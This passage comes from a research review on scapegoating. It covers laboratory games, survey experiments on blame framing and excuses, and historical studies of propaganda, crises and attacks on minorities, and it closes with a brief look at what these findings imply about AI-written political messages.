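A simple comparison of the two amounts after a serious wrong wouldn't prove scapegoating, because people who dislike Roma might take more from them whatever had happened. The researchers therefore used a method called difference-in-differences, which measures how much the gap between the groups grows when the wrongdoer does harm. When the victim lost nothing, punishers destroyed an average of €0.13 of a majority scapegoat's pay, and the estimated gap between the two kinds of scapegoat was zero. The slopes then give approximate amounts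 for the largest loss:

| Victim's loss | Majority scapegoat | Roma scapegoat | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | €0.13 | €0.13 | €0.00 |
| €8 | 0.13 + 8 × 0.08 = €0.77 | 0.13 + 8 × 0.16 = €1.41 | €0.64 |
| Increase | €0.64 | €1.28 | €0.64 |

The €0.64 in the bottom right corner is the difference-in-differences, the additional amount that a Roma bystander lost because somebody else had committed the worst possible wrong. It comes to 8% of his pay. Because of rounding, Bauer and colleagues report the difference between the slopes as 0.09 instead of 0.08, which would make the amount €0.72, or 9% of his pay.

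Punishers varied widely around this average. Most never punished the scapegoat, so the whole effect comes from about 78 people. Part of the effect arose because more people punished the scapegoat when that person was Roma. Each additional euro of harm raised the share who punished by 2.9 percentage points for a Roma scapegoat, compared with 1.8 points for a majority scapegoat. Those who punished also increased the amount by €0.39 per euro of harm for a Roma scapegoat, compared with €0.20 for a majority one.

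The design rules out several explanations. The punishers knew who had destroyed the money, so they cannot have thought the scapegoat was guilty. A constant dislike of Roma would have shown up even when nobody had been harmed, and it did not. The bias also appeared when the wrongdoer came from the majority, so it was not collective punishment of Roma for what another Roma had done.

Bauer and colleagues can't tell which of the remaining explanations is right. Anger may weaken people's control over hostility they normally restrain, or seeing bad behaviour may make their own seem more acceptable. Some punishers may also have resented a Roma man for keeping €8 when a victim from their own group had lost his pay. In that case, they were partly objecting to unequal earnings, which wouldn't require anger.

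Another 484 young Roma adults also played the game as punishers. They too punished scapegoats more when the victim had lost more, by €0.09 per euro lost, but the estimated difference between majority and Roma scapegoats was only €0.01 and may well be zero. This fits the older view that people more easily displace anger onto a weak and disliked group than onto a dominant one. However, the contrast between Roma and majority punishers is less certain because it narrowly misses statistical significance.

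There are also reasons to be careful with the Roma results. When nobody had been harmed, Roma punishers destroyed an average of €0.97 of a Roma scapegoat's pay, compared with €0.13 among majority punishers in the equivalent case. Some Roma participants may have misunderstood the game, since only 77% answered all the test questions correctly within two attempts, compared with 99% of the majority students. Excluding those who failed did not change the finding about bias. All the experimenters came from the majority, which may have influenced what Roma participants were willing to do, even though they decided in private.

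Bauer and colleagues call their experiment the first controlled test of whether people scapegoat a stereotyped minority more than their own group. The earlier experiment with Dutch and Moroccan children tested much the same thing, but its targets were fictional and taking their money cost the children nothing. It still serves as a rough replication, because in both experiments discrimination appeared only after a provocation. Others can check the calculations using Bauer and colleagues' replication package (2022), but no independent team appears to have repeated the game with new participants.

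The low stakes make it hard to predict behaviour outside the game. The harshest punishment cost 80 cents, and each decision had only a 10% chance of counting. Bauer and colleagues note that each unit spent on punishment usually takes three units from the target in such games, but here it took ten, and they ask whether the pattern would hold if punishment were more expensive. Someone who attacks a neighbour can lose a job or spend years in prison. But people outside the laboratory may also be far angrier than students who have watched a stranger lose €8.

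### Where a message could make a difference

None of these experiments included a political message. The researchers told participants what had happened, picked the target and offered a way to harm it. In real politics, it is often messages that remind people of a grievance, draw attention to one group among many and suggest what to do about it. The Slovak punishers had only one bystander to punish, so the game didn't test whether angry people would single out Roma if they had several groups to choose from.

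The results suggest that a message would not always have to convince people of something false. Some punishers hurt a bystander they knew to be innocent, and did so more readily if he was Roma. This fits simple displacement better than theories in which people need a believable story, but it doesn't refute those theories, because they are about whom people hold responsible, and the punishers in the game already knew who was responsible.

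A believable accusation could still greatly increase the harm to a bystander. In a second version of the game, the same people could punish the wrongdoer directly, and their response to the harm was about five times as strong. After the largest loss, majority punishers destroyed an average of €5.23 of the wrongdoer's pay, compared with roughly €0.77 to €1.41 of a bystander's. They also punished Roma wrongdoers more severely than majority ones for the same act. If a message convinced punishers that the bystander was responsible, they might treat him as they treated the wrongdoer, which could do him several times more harm than displacement alone.

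## Survey experiments on messages that assign blame

A message can change whom people hold responsible without accusing anyone. The American political scientist Shanto Iyengar demonstrated this in *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), a book of experiments on television news. Viewers who watched reports about a single case, such as one family in poverty, tended to hold individuals responsible, often the poor themselves, while those who watched reports about general conditions, such as the national poverty rate, looked more to society and the government. The strength of the pattern varied by issue.

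Later researchers tested open accusations, usually by showing randomly chosen people different versions of an invented news article and questioning them a few minutes later. Much of this work concerns populist messages, which present ordinary people as the innocent victims of a corrupt elite and, in right-wing versions, of immigrants too.

### Blaming the European Union or the Dutch government

Hameleers, Bos and de Vreese (2017), in *They did it*, gave 721 Dutch adults an online newspaper article about the worsening job market. Some versions blamed the European Union, some the Dutch government and some nobody. Each came in an angry and a fearful style, and a control group read a version with neither blame nor emotion. All versions used the same statistics and quoted the same source.

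Afterwards, participants wrote down who or what they thought was most responsible, in answer to a question modelled on Iyengar's. Articles that blamed the government multiplied the odds that people would name the government by 5.48, and articles that blamed the EU multiplied the odds that they would name the EU by 21.13. The probabilities rose by smaller factors. If 30 in 100 readers would have named the government anyway, the odds would be 30 to 70. Multiplying those odds by 5.48 gives 164 to 70, or a probability of about 70%. Readers would then be 2.3 times as likely to name the government, although *They did it* describes the result as 5.48 times as likely. The shift is still very large, but people had read the accusation only minutes earlier, and some may have written down the first culprit that came to mind.

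Participants also rated 19 possible culprits on 7-point scales, and these answers moved much less:

| Whom the article blamed | Average blame on the EU | Average blame on the government |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4.39 | 4.69 |
| The EU | 4.78 | 4.86 |
| The government | 4.33 | 4.78 |

Only the EU's rating rose reliably in response to an accusation, by 0.39 points or about 0.3 standard deviations. The government's rating did not fall when the article blamed the EU, so on this measure the article added blame for the EU without shifting it away from the government. The open question gives a different impression because it asks who is *most* responsible, so a newly named culprit tends to replace an old one.

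Hameleers and colleagues suggest that opinions about the EU are more volatile than opinions about the national government. If so, a distant institution makes a convenient target partly because few people have a settled view of what it does.

Blaming the government in the article had little effect on readers who felt strongly attached to the Netherlands. Their average blame on the government was 4.74 when the article blamed nobody and 4.78 when it blamed the government. Among people with a weak attachment, the average was 4.28 when the article blamed nobody, 4.92 when it blamed the government and 5.37 when it blamed the EU. An accusation against one elite may therefore have led these readers to blame another as well. However, average attachment was 5.43 on a 7-point scale and the cut-off for a weak attachment was about 4, so few people can have belonged to this group.

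Fearful articles worked better than angry ones, at least when they blamed the EU. Among people who read a fearful article, those whose version blamed the EU gave the EU an average rating of 4.89, compared with 4.33 when the article named no culprit. For the angry articles, the averages were 4.69 and 4.46, a difference that could be due to chance. This fits a theory that fear makes people look for new information, while anger makes them rely on what they already think. But the articles differed in more than emotion, because the angry ones demanded punishment for specific actors and the fearful ones asked institutions for protection.

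The same participants rated how likely they were ever to vote for each Dutch party. In the doctoral thesis *They did it!*, Hameleers (2017) reports that articles blaming political elites made participants more inclined to vote for the right-wing populist Freedom Party and less inclined to vote for the largest governing party. Changes in how participants assigned blame statistically accounted for part of this effect. The effect was clear for articles that blamed the government but only marginal for those that blamed the EU, which is surprising given the ratings in the table. The experiment included only the 38% of recruits who passed a test of how carefully they read short texts, so its participants were probably more attentive than ordinary newspaper readers.

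### One problem, two culprits

In *The effects of populism as a social identity frame on persuasion and mobilisation*, Bos, Schemer and colleagues (2020) report the closest thing to a direct test of swapping targets, an experiment conducted in early 2017 with 7,286 people in 14 European countries and Israel. Everyone read a news item warning that people's incomes would soon buy less. A quarter read a purely factual version. The others read versions that described hardworking citizens as the victims of politicians, immigrants, or both. The source was the same fictional foundation in every version.

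The researchers measured two outcomes on 7-point scales. The first was agreement that the economy would decline and that policy had to change to protect purchasing power. The second was readiness to act, meaning willingness to share the article, discuss it with a friend or sign a petition. Their estimates imply these differences from the factual version:

| Whom the article blamed | Agreement | Readiness to act |
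|---|---|---|
| Political elites | +0.15 | +0.04 |
| Immigrants | −0.05 | −0.31 |
| Both | −0.04 | −0.13 |

Blaming elites slightly increased agreement with the warning, by about 0.11 standard deviations, but did not increase readiness to act. Blaming immigrants alone left agreement roughly unchanged and reduced readiness to act by about 0.18 standard deviations. Blaming both groups lowered agreement by 0.19 points compared with blaming elites alone, cancelling the gain. Bos and colleagues had expected it to raise agreement, because they thought two enemies would seem more threatening than one.

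They also report each accusation's average effect across articles with and without the other one. Blaming elites raised agreement by 0.08 points, while blaming immigrants lowered agreement by 0.12 points and readiness to act by 0.24.

Across countries, the effect of blaming elites on agreement ranged from −0.20 in Germany to +0.23 in Spain, and the effect of blaming immigrants on readiness to act ranged from −0.56 in Greece to +0.17 in Poland. With only about 500 participants per country, chance alone would produce much of this variation.

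The experiment has a serious limitation as a test of steering, because it did not measure whom participants blamed. Participants did report whom the *article* held responsible, but only as a check that they had understood it. Someone could have finished the anti-immigrant version blaming immigrants more than before while agreeing less that the economy would decline. The experiment shows how the choice of target affects a message's appeal, but not how far the message shifts blame. The factual version also did not describe citizens as hardworking victims, so sympathy for them may explain part of the differences. Bos and colleagues left out of this analysis the versions in the original experiment that blamed capitalists.

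### Whether a sense of grievance makes people easier to mobilise

If grievances make people look for a scapegoat, the accusation against immigrants should have worked best on those who felt most cheated. Before showing participants the article, Bos and colleagues measured relative deprivation, the sense of getting less than one deserves. Participants rated their agreement with three statements, such as "I never received what I in fact deserved", on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average answer was 4.3.

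Deprivation made no reliable difference to how much the accusations changed agreement, but it did matter for readiness to act. If *D* is a person's deprivation score, the estimated effects on readiness were:

- blaming elites: −0.236 + 0.062 × *D*
- blaming immigrants: −0.598 + 0.086 × *D*

| Deprivation score | Effect of blaming elites | Effect of blaming immigrants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | −0.17 | −0.51 |
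| 4.3 (average) | +0.03 | −0.23 |
| 7 (highest) | +0.20 | 0.00 |

Blaming elites mobilised roughly the most deprived quarter of the participants. The message blaming immigrants did not mobilise participants on average. It provoked a backlash that disappeared among people with a strong grievance, but even those with the highest possible deprivation score were no readier to act than if they had read only the facts.

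People who felt more deprived also agreed more, whatever the article said. Each additional point on the deprivation scale was associated with 0.28 points more agreement, over three times the average effect of blaming elites. This is a correlation, since researchers can't randomly assign a sense of deprivation, but it suggests that people's existing discontent mattered more than whom a single article blamed.

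Bos and colleagues offer two main explanations for the backlash. Readers may have found it far-fetched to blame immigrants for a loss of purchasing power and mentally argued against the article. Or they may have agreed with it but not wanted to admit it. The backlash also depended on political views. The 18% of participants who placed themselves on the far right were no less ready to act after reading an anti-immigrant article.

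Another Dutch experiment suggests that people hesitate to pass on accusations in general. In *Threat and blame frames in political rhetoric about societal issues*, van der Plas, Todorova and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 2017, when 1,825 adults each watched a short video about immigration, climate change or healthcare. The narrator described the issue neutrally, stressed its dangers or blamed somebody for it, such as companies that take advantage of the sick. Compared with the neutral videos, those that blamed somebody increased anger more than those that stressed dangers. People who felt worse after a video were more willing to share it, but among people who felt equally bad, those who had heard an accusation were less willing to share. The extra bad feeling that the accusations caused would offset only about a quarter of this reluctance. A second experiment, in which 27 people watched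 all the versions and gave "applause" instead of sharing, found the same pattern.

*Fear and Anger in Great Britain* reports that, in an older survey, people who held somebody responsible for the financial crisis were more likely than those who blamed nobody to feel angry about it rather than afraid. The survey can't establish whether blame causes anger or angry people look for somebody to blame. The increase in anger from the videos shows that blame can cause anger, so an accusation may intensify a grievance as well as direct it at a target.

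### Excuses for saying what people already think

If people keep quiet because they fear disapproval, a message could change what they say and do without changing what they believe, just by giving them an acceptable reason. *Justifying Dissent* (Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues, 2023) describes this with a simple model. Somebody who publicly supports a policy gains satisfaction of β(*w* + *t*), where *w* is the benefit they expect society to get from the policy and *t* is their personal taste for it. They also face a social penalty of γ(*T* − *t̄*), where *T* is the taste that the audience infers from hearing them speak and *t̄* is the average taste in the population. The weights β and γ set how much the satisfaction and the penalty matter to them. People speak if the satisfaction exceeds the penalty.

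In the invented town, the policy might be to bar newcomers from public housing, and a high *t* might mean disliking newcomers. Suppose five residents support the ban in public and all five dislike newcomers. Listeners can then safely treat support for the ban as a sign of dislike. Someone then publishes a report arguing that newcomers caused the housing shortage. It raises *w* for 15 residents who have nothing against newcomers, and they begin to support the ban too. Now only 5 of 20 supporters, or 25%, dislike newcomers, so *T* falls and speaking up becomes easier for everyone. Another 15 residents who dislike newcomers, and who never believed the report, may then speak up. That would raise the proportion to 20 in 35, or 57%, still well below the original 100%.

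Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2021), in *Disguising prejudice*, tested this on 3,728 Republicans and independents in the United States. Participants could have the researchers give $1 to Fund the Wall, a group raising money for a wall on the Mexican border. The donation cost them nothing, but they were told their decision would appear on a public website, which the researchers would advertise in their city.

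Two groups read about a study by John Lott, who reported that undocumented immigrants in Arizona commit far more crime than citizens. Other researchers dispute his methods. The "excuse" group learned that visitors to the website would know they had read about the study before deciding. The "no excuse" group learned that the website would describe the survey as taking place before the study was published, implying that they had not known about it. Both groups had the same information and expected visitors to learn about the study too, so they differed only in whether visitors could see the study as a possible reason for the donation. A third group did not read about the study.

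About 49% of the third group donated. Reading about the study without being able to use it as an excuse raised this by less than one percentage point, and being able to use it added another 6.3 points. The study seems to have persuaded hardly anyone to donate, but it made donating more respectable. The excuse had a larger effect in counties with fewer Republican voters, where participants could expect more disapproval, although this difference was statistically clear only after adjusting for participants' personal characteristics. A shorter version of the experiment, run with 1,373 new participants just before the 2020 election, found a similar but slightly smaller effect.

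The excuse also affects how other people judge the donor. Bursztyn and colleagues told 3,047 Democrats about an earlier participant who had donated to Fund the Wall, and asked why they thought that person had donated. When the donor had not known about Lott's study, 17% of the Democrats used a word related to intolerance, such as "racist", compared with about 10% when the donor had known about it. The proportion who used a word related to gullibility rose from 7% to about 10% when the donor had known about the study.

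In the third experiment, on Twitter, 517 Republicans and Republican-leaning independents watched a clip in which the Fox News host Tucker Carlson argued that non-citizens commit more violent crime. They could then join a campaign to deport all illegal Mexican immigrants, and those who joined chose whether to schedule a tweet promoting it. One version of the tweet said that they had received a link to the clip before joining, and the other said that they had received it afterwards. Of those shown the "before" version, 65% agreed to schedule it, compared with 48% for the "after" version. The researchers ensured that no tweet was posted. Everyone offered a tweet had already joined the campaign privately, so the 17-point difference reflects willingness to promote the campaign publicly rather than a difference in private views.

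Liberals respond in similar ways. In *Justifying Dissent*, liberals read a *Washington Post* article in which a Princeton criminologist argued that more police officers on the street reduce violent crime. They were 11 percentage points more likely to tweet against defunding the police if the tweet implied that they had read the article before making up their minds. When other Democrats and independents saw such tweets, 40% refused the writer a $1 bonus, compared with 47% when the tweet did not imply this. Both effects appeared smaller when the tweet left out the criminologist's credentials and the reference to scientific evidence, though these differences could be due to chance.

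This experiment also shows that people can use an excuse without being bigots. Many Democrats opposed defunding the police for reasons unrelated to race and feared that others would suspect them of racism. An excuse protects both these people and those who are prejudiced. The experiments measure how far disapproval had kept people silent, but not how many people were in each group.

The excuse mechanism means that a campaign against a scapegoat has less need to persuade people, just as the Slovak punishers needed no false belief to harm a bystander. An article can serve as an excuse even if few people read it, as long as it looks like it could convince someone. Surveys that ask people privately whom they blame would miss this change completely.

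It may also help explain why the anti-immigrant article in the 15-country experiment reduced readiness to act. That article gave little evidence for its accusation, so sharing it could make a person look prejudiced. Citing a scholarly study or a well-known broadcaster protects people better from that impression. But the American experiments recruited mostly people likely to sympathise with the message, while the 15-country experiment recruited a cross-section of the public, and this might explain the different results just as well.

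### Crises as excuses

An economic crisis can also provide an excuse, because it makes worries about jobs more believable. In *Scapegoating During Crises*, Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues told 1,952 Americans about Mike, a factory worker who lost his job in the 2008 financial crisis and joined an anti-immigration organisation. Half read that he joined shortly before the crisis, and half read that he joined shortly after. All the participants then explained in their own words why they thought he had joined.

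| Words used to explain Mike's decision | Joined before the crisis | Joined after the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Related to xenophobia | 9.9% | 4.9% |
| Related to work | 73.8% | 80.2% |

The crisis halved the use of words such as "racist" and "bigot" to condemn Mike. Most of the change came from people who had voted for Joe Biden, among whom the proportion using such words fell from 16.4% to about 8%. Among Trump voters it fell from 3% to just under 2%, which may be due to chance.

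Bursztyn and colleagues infer that xenophobes can express themselves with less social disapproval during a downturn, but the experiment tested only how an audience judges them. No participant had to decide whether to join or say anything. Even when Mike joined while he still had a secure job, nearly three quarters of the respondents mentioned work, so most people apparently did not need a crisis to give him the benefit of the doubt.

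Immigrants had not caused Mike's factory to go bankrupt, but losing his job gave him an understandable reason to be angry. Respondents could accept this as an explanation without thinking he was right about immigrants. Someone who wants to attack a convenient target during a crisis may therefore not need a good argument that the target is responsible, because the hardship makes the attack look less malicious.

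### The average of 138 framing experiments

The results of a single experiment depend heavily on its topic, wording and participants, so *Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2022) combines the results of 138 experiments on political framing. On average, frames had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions, small effects when people also encountered a competing frame, and negligible effects on behaviour.

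The effects in the 15-country experiment were all smaller than a fifth of a standard deviation, the usual benchmark for a small effect, even though participants saw no rebuttal to the article. This may be partly because the versions of the article differed only in a few phrases about who was to blame, while other framing experiments change much more of the text. The experiment's large sample also made it less likely that chance would exaggerate the effects.

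The small effects found with competing frames are a better estimate for people who hear both sides of a dispute, while the medium effects are a better estimate for people who hear only one side. How many people hear only one side depends on the local media and on who can afford to publish, including with AI-written messages.

A difference in design may explain why Bursztyn and colleagues found a 17-point difference in people's willingness to tweet, despite the negligible effect on behaviour in framing experiments. Most framing experiments compare people who received different messages, whereas Bursztyn and colleagues gave both groups the same message and varied what others would know about it. Standard framing experiments usually record behaviour or intentions in private, where nobody needs an excuse, so they would tend to miss the effect of having one. However, approving a tweet or giving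 away a researcher's dollar takes almost no effort, and a reason that is good enough for a tweet may not be enough to make someone join a march or change their vote.

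## Historical studies of crises, propaganda and attacks on minorities

Historical records show how people acted when the stakes were high, including how they voted and whether they denounced or killed their neighbours. But nobody assigned the crises or the propaganda at random, so researchers have to find places or years that differed in one respect, such as whether a bank failed or a radio signal arrived, and argue that they were otherwise alike.

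### Cotton prices and lynching

Carl Hovland and Robert Sears of Yale published the best-known study of this kind in 1940, a year after *Frustration and Aggression*, which Sears co-wrote. They compared the number of Black people lynched in the American South each year from 1882 to 1930 with cotton prices and an index of the national economy. They found more lynchings in years when the economy was weak and took this as evidence of displaced aggression.

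Comparing years is risky because two series that both drift over time can correlate even if they are unrelated. In 1946 Alexander Mintz objected that the relationship became much weaker once he removed the long-run trend in lynching. In 1988 Hepworth and West tried again with methods that remove whatever could be predicted from each series' own past. They found no apparent link with cotton prices, but lynchings still had a correlation of about −0.4 with the national index, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one.

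Green, Glaser and Rich (1998), in *From Lynching to Gay Bashing*, showed how fragile that correlation was by changing one part of the analysis at a time:

| Change to the 1988 analysis | Correlation |
|---|---|
| None | −0.42 |
| Use the number of lynchings, not its logarithm | −0.20 |
| Stop in 1920 | −0.22 |
| Use growth in national output per person | −0.17 |
| Continue to 1938 | −0.13 |

On a logarithmic scale, a fall from 10 lynchings to 5 counts the same as a fall from 100 to 50, so the 1920s, when lynchings were rarer, have far more influence on the result.

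The years just after 1930 are the hardest for the theory to explain. Output per person fell by 8.5% in 1931 and by another 15.4% in 1932, yet lynchings fell from 20 to 12 and then to 6.

Green and colleagues also examined police records of hate crimes in New York City from 1987 to 1995, a period in which unemployment fell to 4.3% and then climbed to 13%. They compared unemployment with attacks on five groups in the same month and up to a year later. Four of the 65 correlations were statistically significant, when chance would produce about three, and only two of the four had the predicted sign. Hate crimes were more common in mostly white neighbourhoods where minorities were moving in, so the records were good enough to show some patterns.

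These results don't refute the laboratory experiments, which measured aggression within minutes of a provocation. Green and colleagues suggest that anger may fade before a group can organise an attack. They also suggest that the public lacked a culprit for its economic troubles, since public officials who defended lynching accused Black people of immorality, not of damaging the economy. Voters do tend to punish governments for bad economies, but they constantly hear in election campaigns that the government is responsible. Green and colleagues offer this as speculation and support it with examples such as the propaganda about Black workers that preceded the St. Louis riots of 1917.

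If they are right, somebody prominent probably has to make the accusation. *Hate Groups and Hate Crime*, which compared American states between 2002 and 2008, found little evidence that hate crime was associated with organised hate groups and only weak evidence that it was associated with economic hardship.

### A bank failure with a named culprit

Danatbank, Germany's second-largest bank, collapsed in the banking crisis of July 1931 after a textile company went bankrupt owing it the equivalent of 80% of the bank's equity. The crisis had other causes, including a bank failure in Austria, withdrawals by foreign depositors and a dispute over war reparations, but the press concentrated on Danatbank and its Jewish head, Jakob Goldschmidt. Nazi newspapers called him a "bank Jew" and presented the collapse as proof of a Jewish conspiracy. Goldschmidt may have been partly responsible for his bank's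 losses, but German Jews as a group were not, so blaming them was scapegoating.

*Financial crises and political radicalization* (Doerr, Gissler and colleagues, 2021) compares about 200 German cities. In nearly half of them, Danatbank had a branch or strong ties to local companies. Between the elections of September 1930 and July 1932, the Nazi share of the vote rose by 17.2 percentage points in the average city. It rose by 2.9 points more in Danatbank's cities than in otherwise similar ones. Before the bank failed, support for the Nazis had followed the same path in both groups.

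Incomes also fell further in Danatbank's cities, but this explained no more than about a tenth of the difference in votes. Dresdner Bank, which failed in the same crisis, provides a useful comparison:

| Bank present in the city | Extra change in income | Extra change in Nazi vote |
|---|---|---|
| Danatbank | −6.5% | +2.9 points |
| Dresdner Bank | −6.9% | −0.1 points |

The two bank failures did about the same economic damage, but only Danatbank's affected voting. Publicity is a more likely explanation than Jewish management alone, because Dresdner Bank also had many Jews in senior positions. In the newspapers that Doerr and colleagues could search, most of them Austrian, mentions of Goldschmidt rose about fiftyfold during the crisis, while mentions of Dresdner Bank's managers barely changed.

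Publicity is also the main weakness of the comparison. Danatbank was far more prominent in the news than Dresdner Bank, and its customers may have turned against the government or the whole financial system without blaming Jews. The study measured votes, and people had many reasons to vote for the Nazis.

The effect was larger in cities with a history of antisemitism. In the 44 cities where antisemitic parties had won votes before the First World War, Danatbank's presence added 6.0 points to the Nazi gain, compared with 1.9 points in the other 152. The figures were similar for cities with and without a history of pogroms (violent attacks on Jewish communities), at 5.1 and 1.8 points. In a stricter test that followed the same cities over several elections, the difference was clear for pogroms but only borderline for party votes.

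Doerr and colleagues also found that persecution of Jews after 1933, measured by deportations, attacks on synagogues and letters to an antisemitic newspaper, was about 0.27 standard deviations higher in Danatbank's cities. This result is also borderline.

The bank's failure explains only a small part of the Nazi rise. An extra 2.9 points in just under half the cities accounts for about 1.3 points of the average gain of 17.2. The crisis's full effect may have been larger, because a comparison between cities misses any effect the crisis had on the whole country at once.

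### German radio before and after the Nazis controlled it

The bank study compared places that suffered to different degrees while the same accusation circulated nationally. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) instead compared places with different radio reception.

German radio avoided politics until 1929. The government then introduced political news that favoured its own side, and kept the Nazis almost entirely off the air until Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933. Hitler had never spoken on the radio before, but he spoke on air 16 times in the five weeks before the March election.

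Adena and colleagues calculated the strength of the radio signal in 958 districts from the position and power of the transmitters. Where reception was better, the Nazis gained fewer votes in 1930 and more in March 1933:

| Election | Actual Nazi vote | Estimate without radio |
|---|---|---|
| September 1930 | 18.2% | 22.3% |
| March 1933 | 43.9% | 41.0% |

The main doubt is that engineers placed transmitters to reach as many listeners as possible rather than at random, so the places with good reception were more urban. Adena and colleagues adjusted for population, distance from large cities and earlier voting, and found that reception did not predict Nazi support in 1928, before radio became political. The reversal in 1933 also makes it hard to attribute the results to permanent differences between districts. But something else could have changed in the same places at the same time. For example,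 the Nazis were also attacking opponents' meetings and arresting Communist leaders, which may have affected well-connected districts more.

The election results show that radio affected support for a party, but they provide little evidence about scapegoating, because the station broadcast relatively few antisemitic messages in 1933 and 1934. Later broadcasts contained more, and from 1939 they constantly repeated the story of a global Jewish conspiracy. To study the later years, Adena and colleagues counted letters that readers sent to the antisemitic newspaper *Der Stürmer* between 1935 and 1938, and deportations of Jews up to 1942, many of which began when ordinary Germans denounced someone. An increase of one standard deviation in signal strength was associated with 22% more letters and 21% more deportations. Radio had no clear effect on the attacks on synagogues in November 1938, possibly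 because the Nazi Party organised them.

Adena and colleagues also compared cities where Jews already lived in the fourteenth century, based on whether they had a pogrom during the Black Death. In the cities with a pogrom, the effect of radio was about three times as large as in the average city. In those without one, the same increase in signal strength reduced deportations by 28% and letters by 45%.

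Adena and colleagues suggest that listeners who knew the propaganda was false came to distrust the regime more, and may have become more willing to hide Jews. If so, the broadcasts did more than provide the kind of excuse Bursztyn and colleagues studied. A signal that nobody will punish an attack might not encourage people who don't want to attack anyone, but it should not make them less hostile. However, an event from 1349 is a very rough measure of attitudes in the 1930s, and the two groups of cities may have differed in other ways.

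Discontent may have mattered too. The effect of radio on letters and deportations was about twice as large where land ownership was one standard deviation more unequal than average. Adena and colleagues expected people in unequal places to be more anxious during an economic crisis and so easier to persuade, but they did not measure anxiety directly.

### Radio and the Rwandan genocide

Before and during the 1994 genocide, the Rwandan station Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) called for the extermination of the Tutsi minority. The Journalist's Resource, a site that summarises research for reporters, describes RTLM as a key outlet for the Hutu-led government. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) attributes about 51,000 perpetrators, or roughly 10% of the violence, to the station.

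Rwanda's hills block radio signals, which gave villages different levels of coverage for reasons that had little to do with politics, according to an earlier version of the study (Yanagizawa, 2009). The study compared these differences with the number of people later prosecuted for genocide violence in each village.

Better broadcast coverage increased participation in violence by both militias and ordinary civilians. It also increased militia violence in neighbouring villages, and this indirect effect was larger than the direct one. A message can therefore cause harm well beyond its audience if the people it reaches recruit or encourage others.

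The main challenge to the estimate is that coverage measures who *could* listen. If many villagers within range had no working radio, or people outside it heard the station elsewhere, a coverage map would be a poor guide to who heard the broadcasts. To settle this, researchers would need to know in detail how Rwandans listened to radio at the time. Hills may also affect how easily militias could reach a village, so the analysis has to separate the effect of the signal from that of the terrain.

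Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't show that the broadcasts changed whom people blamed. Yanagizawa's theoretical model treats the broadcasts as a public signal about the value of violence. Someone who heard them might have joined the killing because they expected others to join or expected to gain from it, without changing their opinion of Tutsi. The estimate also implies that about 90% of the violence would have happened without RTLM.

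### Asian restaurants during the pandemic

In a recent American case, the harm was far less serious and the press much freer. After COVID-19 reached the United States, Donald Trump and many other Republicans blamed China, and Trump used "China virus" or "Chinese virus" in 54 tweets. Owners of Chinese restaurants in the United States had nothing to do with the outbreak.

Huang, Krupenkin and colleagues (2023), in *The cost of anti-Asian racism during the COVID-19 pandemic*, used location data from mobile phones to count visits to about 380,000 restaurants between November 2019 and June 2020. They measured how much more visits to Asian restaurants fell after 13 March 2020 than visits to other restaurants:

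| Type of restaurant | Extra fall in visits |
|---|---|
| All Asian | 18.4% |
| Chinese | 10.9% |
| Other Asian | 25.0% |

Huang and colleagues estimate the lost revenue at $7.42 billion in 2020. They suggest that customers confused one Asian cuisine with another. When they showed 2,345 participants the names of real restaurants, the participants assigned a third of the Asian ones to the wrong country, most often mistaking Korean and Vietnamese restaurants for Chinese ones. But confusion alone can't explain why the other Asian restaurants lost more visits than the Chinese ones. Huang and colleagues think that publicity about struggling Chinatowns led sympathetic customers to support Chinese restaurants in particular.

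The link to political messages is weaker than the headline figures suggest. Asian restaurants lost more visits in areas where more people had voted for Trump in 2016, but visits fell only about 3% further in an area where 75% had voted for him than in one where 25% had. His vote share explained less than half a percent of the variation between areas.

Surveys suggest that blame explains the difference between Republican and Democratic areas somewhat better than fear does. In April 2021, 56% of Trump voters and 32% of Biden voters named Chinese people as the ethnic group most responsible for bringing the virus to the country. But similar shares of the two groups, 25% and 22%, believed that Chinese food carried a higher risk of infection. Blame may not explain most of the fall, which also occurred where few people supported Trump.

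Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of politicians' language from hostility that the disease would have caused anyway. Searches about the safety of Chinese food had already risen in February, weeks before Trump's first "Chinese virus" tweet. Some owners may also have closed their restaurants or cut their hours, although the researchers think this is unlikely to explain the whole decline. Their main estimate adjusts for local case numbers but not lockdown rules, which could skew the estimate if Asian restaurants are more common in cities with strict rules.

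### Hardship, prejudice and control of the medium

Hardship alone did not consistently turn people against minorities. Lynchings fell during the worst years of the Depression, and the failure of Dresdner Bank made cities poorer without increasing support for the Nazis there. A prominent accusation may have made the difference in Danatbank's cities, but none of these studies compares equally poor places where people did and did not hear such an accusation. Researchers also tend to study catastrophes more than crises in which politicians accused a minority and nobody listened, so the famous cases probably make accusations look more powerful than they usually are.

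Prior prejudice mattered in both German studies. It roughly tripled the effect of Danatbank's failure, though the Nazis also gained some extra support in cities with no record of antisemitism. In the radio study, prejudice seems to have determined whether propaganda worked or backfired. This broadly fits Alicke's view that people need less evidence to blame someone they already dislike. A campaign may therefore achieve more by choosing a target its audience already distrusts than by improving its arguments.

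Control of the medium was important on the radio, where one government at a time decided what everyone heard, but it was not necessary elsewhere. In 1931 the accusation against Goldschmidt spread even though the Nazis had no access to radio and the authorities banned their national newspapers for much of the banking crisis. In 2020 Americans could hear politicians defend Chinatowns as easily as they could hear Trump blame China.

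The most serious violence also depended on a state that organised or tolerated it. Miller and colleagues wrote in 1941 that fear of punishment holds aggression back, and RTLM's listeners and the Germans who denounced Jews had little reason to fear it. People who avoid a restaurant don't risk punishment under any government, so a message can cause that kind of harm much more easily.

Real hardship and old prejudices are still common in countries with many competing media, and prominent people still make accusations, but no single sender can silence everyone else. This makes it harder to repeat either the Nazi broadcasts of 1933 or the government broadcasts of 1930, which held the Nazis back partly because the Nazis could not reply. A language model can give a political group more or better messages but not a monopoly, so the newspapers of 1931 are a closer precedent for it than the radio of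 1933.

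## Randomised trials of how far AI arguments move political opinion

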